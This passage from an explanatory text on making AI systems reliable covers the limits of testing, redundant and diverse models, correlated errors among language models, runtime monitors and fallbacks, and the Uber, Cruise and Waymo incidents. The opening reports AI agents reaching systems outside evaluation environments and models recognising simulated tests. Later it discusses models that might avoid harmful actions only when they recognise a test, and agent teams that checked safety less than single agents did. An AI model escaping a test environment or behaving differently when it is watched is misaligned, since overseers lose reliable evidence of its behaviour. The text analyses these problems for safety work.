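During another evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents reached systems outside the test. Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude was told during an outside partner's test that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, which makes an escape from the test environment more dangerous than the same behaviour in the released product.

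UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute made before resuming most of its testing in the autumn: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run and a review of how it designs its tests. An agent without internet access can do less damage, but it may realize from the missing services that it is in a test. Simulated websites are a compromise, though GPT-6 Astra's frequent statements about fabricated results show that they don't always convince a capable model.

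### What the tests can still support

A harmful action in a test shows that the model can take that action under those conditions, and gives the developer a problem to fix. For ordinary tasks, tests can also support an estimate of how often the model succeeds, because recognising a test is unlikely to change the model's answer to a question such as the date of a patient's second visit. If the clinical trial company draws 300 questions at random from those its staff ask, and experts find no mistakes in the answers, the rule of three supports an estimated error rate below 1 in 100 for questions of that kind. The company can also test a new version of the model on the same questions and compare the results before switching.

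The company can't use the rule in the same way for harmful actions that the model might avoid only when it recognises a test. More runs in the same test environment would measure the rate more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether it applies in real use. The company can still limit the damage by restricting what the assistant may do, for example by requiring staff to confirm any booking it proposes.

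## Adding redundant and diverse models

Even a well-tested model is sometimes wrong, so engineers also try to keep a single mistake from causing harm. One way is redundancy, giving several components the same job so that the system can keep working if one fails. Identical copies of a model can protect against hardware faults, but they make the same mistakes when given the same input. Protecting against those mistakes requires versions that fail on different inputs.

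### Ways of combining versions

Two programs can monitor a nuclear reactor, each able to shut it down, so the system misses a danger only if both programs miss it. Three programs can vote, and the system then fails if at least two are wrong. A system can also compare two outputs and stop if they differ. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 did this, which was safe because the crew had backup procedures for landing without them.

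Choosing how to combine models' alerts involves a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two sepsis models each miss 40% of cases and wrongly flag 10% of healthy patients, and that their mistakes are independent. If staff respond when either model raises an alert, they miss 16% of cases but get false alarms for 19% of healthy patients. If they respond only when both do, false alarms fall to 1% but they miss 64% of cases.

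### Why separately built versions fail together

Suppose two teams write the same program without talking to each other, and each program fails on 0.6% of inputs. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both fail on only 0.0036% of inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is usually too optimistic. They defined θ as the chance that a newly written version fails on a given input. On that input, two independently written versions both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

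P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of one version, so the first term comes from simple multiplication. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs and is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose 99% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.5. Each version then fails on 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6% of inputs. Two versions both fail on 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 0.25%, which is 70 times the rate if their failures were independent. When the first version fails, the input is probably hard, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 0.6% to 42%. Adding the second version therefore cuts the failure rate by a factor of 2.4, instead of the 167 expected with independent failures.

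Voting helps even less in this example. A majority vote of three versions fails on 0.50% of inputs, because it has a 50% chance of being wrong on each hard input. Adding more versions never gets the rate below 0.5%. If θ on the hard inputs were 0.6, adding versions would make the system worse, since most versions would be wrong on those inputs and a larger vote would be more likely to give the wrong answer.

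Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder case, in which only a tenth of programs failed on even the hardest inputs and the average program failed on 1 input in 5,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would have been enough if the versions failed independently. They had to invent the distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured one.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

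In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately developed programs fail independently. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before the researchers ran all of them on the same million inputs.

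Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Sharing a university didn't explain this, since one program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times.

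Some programmers made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180° if that point is in the middle and 0° if it is at an end. These programmers handled only one of the two cases. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed whenever the second did.

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and his former students objected that the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had followed a casual process with too little testing. They said that their own experiment, which used stricter methods, had found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can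 make programs fail on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used methods close to those of their critics and again found dependent failures.

Knight and Leveson made the stronger case, because their critics offered no measurements of joint failure. Still, programs of at most about 1,000 lines, written mostly by people with little work experience, may not represent industrial software. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how people develop the versions would probably do little to prevent shared failures.

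In the experiment, redundancy improved reliability on average. Single versions failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and groups of three voting together failed on 0.4 in 10,000. But the benefit varied a great deal. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

### Forcing versions to differ

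Separate teams may still find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a manager makes the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method then has its own chance of failure on each input, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

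The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easier for the other. In the earlier example, suppose each method has its own hard 1% of inputs and the two sets don't overlap. Each version still fails on 0.6% of inputs, but both fail on only about 0.0011%, less than a third of the rate if their failures were independent.

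Nobody could know this beforehand in a real project, because measuring θ for even one input requires many versions. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a very different method may produce a much worse program, in which case two versions built with the better method would have been safer. They conclude that developers must measure how often versions fail together.

### Ensembles and multiple sensors

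An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs a system combines. Developers can easily make one by training the same design several times with different random seeds. Such models differ somewhat, but they share their training data and any errors in its labels. The 50 image classifiers described earlier were usually wrong on heavily pixelated images, so a vote among them would have included few right answers.

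Related models can also dominate a vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, shows that a large family of models with nearly identical errors is worth about one independent vote. A simple count, however, gives every member a vote. Giving each family a single vote can correct this, provided each family is right more often than not.

Different sensors make the inputs diverse. A driverless car may combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting the lidar, but thick fog impairs both. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood extends the result about hard inputs to physical components, which fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent when their failure probability varies with the environment. Using different sensors also doesn't remove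 faults in the processing. If neither sensor's training data included overturned trucks, both models may miss one even in clear weather.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Using language models from different companies may add less diversity than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often that happens.

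Shared mistakes also affect the model judges described in the previous section. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

A common formula shows how correlation weakens a vote. If N voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

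N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses it for repeated attempts by one model at competition mathematics. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and no number of attempts would count as more than 3.3. Telling the model to use a different strategy in each attempt did not solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 between different small models' errors on estimation questions, at which 15 models count as only about 1.5.

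A vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting doesn't reveal which one. A developer would do better here to use the best model alone, assuming a separate set of questions confirms which model is best.

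Choosing models for their diversity helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse ensembles with others of equal capability, and the diverse ones gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The difference was 0.9 per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and was largest on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, at 4.3 per 100. But on that exam the diverse ensembles also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and got 1.2 fewer right.

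*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents. It gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

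Having programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the technique. However, one program accounted for 10,469 failures, and without it the single programs would have averaged 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting one bad program. This helps if developers can't tell which program is bad, but more testing might also have removed it.

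### Agents that leave the checking to others

Adding agents can also reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

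With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models (3 points). A developer therefore can't predict the gap from the model's capability or its result on another task.

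Each programmer in the team built one part of the program, and teams ran the whole program on real data less often. Teams also noticed fewer missed patients and, when they did notice them, tried to fix the problem less often. These differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and for one agent to be responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent, except that Opus 4.6 remained 8 points short on the news task.

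All the models were from Anthropic, and the tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, so the gap may be different with other models or tasks. The teams also divided the work instead of duplicating it, so the experiment doesn't test voting. But it suggests that a second reviewer adds little if nobody is responsible for the whole system, and the same may be true of human reviewers.

### Hardware faults

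Identical copies of a model help against hardware faults because two chips seldom break in the same way at the same time. One such fault is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, for example when radiation hits a memory chip. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit of a parameter of 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm everything else the network calculates.

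In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured how flipping a single bit affects the accuracy of 19 image classifiers. Most had at least one parameter in which a single flip reduced the model's accuracy by more than 90%. They estimated that 40% to 50% of parameters contained a bit whose flip would reduce accuracy by more than 10%. If each of those parameters has only one such bit out of 32, a random flip has a 1% to 2% chance of reducing accuracy that much.

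Error-correcting memory deals with most bit flips. It typically stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. But it protects only stored data, so it doesn't stop silent data corruption that occurs when the processor calculates a wrong result.

Repeating the calculation can reveal such errors. The second run should use a different chip, because a permanently defective one may produce the same error twice. Two runs can only reveal a disagreement, so choosing a result by vote takes a third run and three times the computation of a single run. Engineers must also allow for small rounding differences between healthy chips, and a language model must use the same random choices in each run.

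A checksum takes much less computation for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work. Suppose a chip multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the inputs 5 and 6. The correct outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Adding up each column of the matrix first gives 4 and 6, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If the chip returns 38 instead of 39, the totals no longer match. For a matrix with 1,000 rows, the check adds about 0.1% to the computation needed for the multiplication. It misses errors that cancel out, and it can't detect a parameter that was already wrong when the chip calculated the column totals.

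Running identical copies sometimes helps with software faults too, because some faults appear only when a computer is in an unusual state. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software and survived 82% of software failures. Identical copies offer little protection against a trained model's ordinary mistakes, because a model that misreads a particular scan will usually misread it on every computer.

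### Measuring joint failure

A developer who wants to claim that redundancy makes a system safer can measure the effect as follows. The third step uses a comparison from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026).

1. Decide how the system will combine the versions and what counts as a failure, including cases where it gives no answer.
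2. Run every version on the same representative inputs, and record which versions fail on which inputs.
3. Compare the number of joint failures with the number expected by chance. If two versions fail on F₁ and F₂ of T inputs, independence predicts F₁F₂/T joint failures.
4. Repeat the comparison for different situations and for unusual inputs.
5. Apply the planned rule to the recorded outputs, and compare the whole system with the best single version.
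6. Examine the joint failures for shared causes, such as missing training data or an ambiguous specification. Fix what can be fixed, then test on new inputs.

Suppose two versions each fail on 60 of 10,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.36. If the developer finds 25, the failures are far from independent. For a system that fails only when both versions do, the developer can then claim a failure rate below about 0.35% at 95% confidence. With no joint failures, the rule of three would lower that bound to 0.03%. Multiplying the individual rates gives 0.0036%, but the test is too small to support a figure that low. For the same reason, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that aviation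 requires.

Nogueira and colleagues applied their method to programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. A vote of five programs raised the share of problems solved without any mistake from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language made less difference than changing the model, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs failed together even more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values.

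The developer has to repeat the measurement when any version changes. For example, if two suppliers start building on the same underlying model, their products could begin to fail together even if each becomes more accurate.

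## Monitors, abstention and safe fallbacks

Several different models can all miss the same hazard, so engineers also prepare for model errors. They add a runtime monitor, which checks the model while it is in use, and a fallback, which is what the system does when the model may be unreliable. They also need a rule for switching from the model to the fallback.

In 2021, Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed five software architects about such designs. Common practices included checking a model's inputs, rejecting outputs that broke a business rule, and keeping a default output ready so the system could keep running. But these designs played only a small part in practice, and developers and buyers often didn't know how to apply them.

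### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha introduced a design called Simplex for control systems. It combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network that drives a car, with a simple one that engineers can verify, such as a program that only brakes. The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The capable controller proposes an action.
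2. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If so, the system carries out the action.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The monitor has to act before the car is in danger, because after that it may be too late to brake. As an invented example, suppose the simple controller takes half a second to react and then slows the car by 5 metres per second each second. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), the car travels 10 metres before braking and 40 metres while braking, so the monitor must act while an obstacle is still at least 50 metres away. If its sensor reliably detects obstacles up to 60 metres away, the car is guaranteed to stop in time only at speeds up to about 50 mph, however good the neural network is.

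With this design, engineers only have to prove that the monitor and the simple controller work, without proving anything about the neural network. But a very cautious monitor makes the car stop too often.

### What Synergistic Simplex guarantees

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce this needless stopping. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program looks for obstacles in lidar data and stops the car if the neural network has missed one. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. But it has no information about where the lanes are, so it may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

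The new design adds two links. The first sends the position of the missed obstacle from the safety program to the planner, which can then propose another action before the program brakes. The second sends the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries to the safety program, which then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

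Safety standards prohibit the second link, because an error in the ML component could disable the safeguard against that error. Bansal and colleagues proved that the link preserves the original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. If only the obstacle detector fails, the car still stops in time. The proof holds only if the safety program uses nothing that the obstacle detector relies on, such as an earlier processing step.

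The link does add risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the same for an obstacle error, and f₃ the probability that a lane error also misleads the safety program. When both detectors fail, the probability of unsafe driving is

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety program
- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the lane link added

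With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 92%, 20% and 56%. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but its size depends on f₃, which they did not measure. The two detectors also share sensors, so one cause, such as glare, might affect both even though neither uses the other's output.

They tested the lane link in a simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the neural network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs in each situation:

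| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With the lane link | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both safety designs stopped the car, so it did not finish the route. In a second simulator, the link to the planner let the car finish the route in 29 of 39 such runs. Bansal and colleagues did not test the two links together.

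The simulated roads had clear weather and no traffic, and ten runs without a collision are only enough to suggest a collision rate below about 26%. Confidence in the design therefore depends on the proof, which assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who walks into the road.

### Abstention

No simple, verifiable program can read a photograph of a retina, so an eye-screening model needs a different fallback. The usual one is abstention, in which the model declines to answer and a specialist looks at the photograph instead. Typically, the model abstains when the probability it gives its top answer is below a threshold. The following invented figures show what different thresholds might do for 10,000 photographs:

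| Share answered | Sent to a specialist | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 500 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 225 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 96 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% |

Sending the first 1,000 photographs to specialists removes 275 of the model's mistakes. Increasing the number from 2,000 to 5,000 removes only 76 more and requires 3,000 extra readings. Specialists also make mistakes, especially on difficult photographs. If they misread 10% of the first 1,000, the clinic ends up with 325 wrong results instead of 225.

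The model makes the 20 mistakes in the last row with high confidence. Such mistakes may be much more common after a distribution shift, since a model can be just as confident about photographs from an unfamiliar camera but wrong more often.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, gives a guarantee that a simple threshold lacks. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For the eye model, the simplest version works like this:

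1. Set aside 999 labelled photographs that the developers did not use for training.
2. Give each photograph a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct grade of disease.
3. Sort the scores and use the 900th lowest as the cutoff. With n photographs and an allowed error rate of α, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new photograph, calculate a score for every possible grade and return those at or below the cutoff.

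Suppose the cutoff is 0.8, so the method returns every grade with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives 55% to "no disease", 30% to "mild" and 15% to "severe", the set contains "no disease" and "mild", and the clinic sends the photograph to a specialist. If the model gives 95% to "no disease", the set contains only that grade and the system can answer.

The score for the new photograph's correct grade and the 999 earlier scores make 1,000 in total. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This guarantee holds for any model, though a poor model will produce large sets.

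This reasoning assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 1,000 photographs is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If a clinic buys a new camera and only 75% of the new photographs score at or below the cutoff, the sets will contain the right grade only 75% of the time. The method doesn't detect this drop, so staff would have to label some of the new photographs to discover it.

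Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all photographs. Suppose the method returns a single grade for 60% of photographs, and longer lists that always include the right grade for the rest. The 10% of photographs it gets wrong are then all among those with single grades, so about 17% of single grades are wrong. A clinic that acts on single grades should therefore measure their error rate separately.

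### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also look for inputs that differ from the training data. Some detectors flag an input when the model's top probability is low, and others measure its distance from the training examples. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* that developers use shifts in the data as a substitute for measuring accuracy, because the right answers are often unavailable while a system is running.

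Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, added such a detector to a simulated convoy of vehicles that reads traffic signs. For each of an image's three colour channels, the detector calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference from the training images at least as large as the one observed. It flags the image if any of the three probabilities is 1% or lower. If each channel meets this threshold for 1% of familiar signs, the detector falsely flags between 1% and 3% of them.

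Detectors also miss unfamiliar inputs. In 2018, Shiyu Liang and colleagues tested detectors on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar images. A detector that flagged images when the classifier's highest class probability was low missed 34.7% of images from another collection. Their method, ODIN, missed 4.3%, but they had tuned it using unfamiliar images, which a clinic can't do for a camera it has never seen.

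Models that estimate how likely an image is can fail to detect inputs unlike their training data. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10's own images.

Those laboratory results are for older methods, and newer detectors do better on some benchmarks. There is less evidence from real use. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 136 works on monitoring and cite an earlier review that found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring AI in healthcare.

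Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch every mistake, because a model can misread a familiar scan. The detector may also flag photographs from a new camera even when the model reads them correctly.

### The cost of false alarms

As with the judge model that looked for rare harmful answers, most of a monitor's alarms can be false when dangerous mistakes are rare. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a fleet of driverless cars crosses a million junctions a day and makes a dangerous mistake at 1 in 10,000 of them. The monitor catches 95% of these mistakes and raises a false alarm at 1% of the other junctions:

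| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistake | 95 | 5 |
| No dangerous mistake | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. If every alarm stops a car, the fleet makes about 10,000 needless stops a day, some of which could cause rear-end collisions. If a person instead reviews each alarm for 30 seconds, the reviews take 84 hours a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. With so many false alarms, designers have a strong reason to delay or suppress alarms, as Uber did in its test cars.

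### A human backup: Uber, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat as the backup. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains this timeline:

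| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and ignored her earlier positions after each change |
| 1.2 | It recognised an imminent collision and began a one-second pause in which it would not brake |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, and the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
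| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Uber had introduced the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. The car travelled about 60 feet during the pause. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not if it could only make it less severe.

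The operator of Uber's automated car had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and people tend to stop paying attention when they monitor an automated system and seldom have to intervene.

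The car, a Volvo, also came with collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber switched off these safeguards while its own software was driving. After the crash, Uber made these systems available again and let its software brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when a collision was unavoidable.

### A pull-over manoeuvre: Cruise, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise. According to an engineering analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped within two seconds. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, its software did not detect this. The car drove on for about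 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the woman underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the robotaxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. The car stopped when it did only because its software detected a slipping wheel, and it might otherwise have gone as far as 100 feet.

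Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that, despite the wording, this means only a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. He also suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced Cruise's design. Cruise later changed the software and issued a recall.

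### Remote staff: Waymo, December 2025

Waiting for remote staff can also cause harm if too many cars need them at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog.

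In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended service at 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

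SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops. It also reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative acknowledging a "small number of instances" of obstruction.

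Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people can each answer two requests a minute, and requests rise from 20 to 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front of the queue. The staff could easily handle ordinary requests, which come at different times, but a power cut makes many cars send requests at once. Stalled cars also block one another, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car separately, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law.

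Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there request help less often. This shortens the queue but leaves more decisions to the cars' software. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings led to a crash, that would only be evidence of a crash rate below about 1 in 2,300 crossings, and staff helped with some of them. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has per car, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it has enough.

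### Whether a safe state exists

A fallback is easiest to design if the system has a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can stop working without hurting anyone. Whether it has one can depend on the moment:

| System | Fallback | When the fallback can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Stop or pull over | On a railway crossing, in front of an ambulance, or with a person under the car |
| Aircraft in flight | Pilots or a simpler controller keep flying until landing | If the pilots get too little warning or the backup also fails |
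| Eye-screening model | Send the photograph to a specialist | If the patient waits too long for an appointment |
| Sepsis model | Show staff that no score is available | If they take a missing alert to mean low risk |
| Agent that books clinical visits | Pass the task to staff | If it has cancelled the old visit but not booked the new one |

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep working. A car's braking program may need to run for only five seconds, while a backup flight controller may need to run for two hours. The flight controller also has to handle wind, turns and a landing, so it can't be as simple as a program that only brakes.

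Doing nothing isn't always safe on the ground either. The chemical reactor that Leveson described overheated because its computer left all settings unchanged after an alarm. Designers can use several levels of fallback. In the convoy that Arshadizadeh and colleagues simulated, the vehicles drive more cautiously after a minor problem and brake hard after several serious ones. If sign recognition is unreliable, the vehicles switch to a simpler form of cruise control.

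### Testing with injected faults

Developers can test these designs without waiting for the model to make a mistake. In fault injection, they cause a fault on purpose and watch how the system responds. If testers imitate 300 missed obstacles and the car stops safely every time, the rule of three supports the claim that the fallback fails in fewer than 1% of such cases.

This holds only if the injected faults resemble real ones. If the model mostly misses obstacles in fog, which also impairs the lidar, tests in clear weather make the fallback look too good. Testers should therefore inject faults under the conditions in which the model actually fails, using a simulator or closed track where people could get hurt. They should repeat the tests after any change to the model, monitor or fallback. A basic set for a driverless car would include these:

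| Part | What testers do | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Replay actions from an empty road with an obstacle present | How many obstacles it catches, and how early |
| Monitor | Run ordinary trips without a fault | How many false alarms it raises per day |
| Monitor | Disconnect a sensor that it shares with the model | Whether it reports the loss or treats missing data as an empty road |
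| Switch | Trigger an alarm at the highest permitted speed | The time until the car brakes, including any deliberate pause |
| Switch | Make the classification of an object change repeatedly | Whether the system still tracks the object and reacts in time |
| Switch | Shut down the monitor | Whether the fallback takes over |
| Fallback | Simulate a collision and put an error in the map | Whether the car stays still until someone has checked around and under it |
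| Fallback | Inject a fault after a long, uneventful drive | How quickly the human backup notices and takes over |
| Fallback | Make every car request help at once, then cut the connection | The longest wait, and whether waiting cars block emergency vehicles |
| Fallback | Remove the fault | Whether the model regains control only when that is safe |

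## Explanation methods and how they misdescribe a model

Tests and monitors can reveal that a model makes mistakes without revealing why. The developers of the pneumonia classifier, for example, could have cropped the metal token out of the scans if they had known that the model relied on it. Developers can learn what a model relies on by using one simple enough to read, or by applying a post hoc explanation method to one they can't read. A post hoc explanation helps them find faults only if it accurately describes what the output depended on.

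### Models that people can read directly

Some models consist of a few rules or a short points score. For example, a hypothetical model might predict a new arrest if a released prisoner is under 21 or has more than three past convictions, and no new arrest otherwise. Anyone can apply these rules by hand. The rules are the model's whole calculation, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong.

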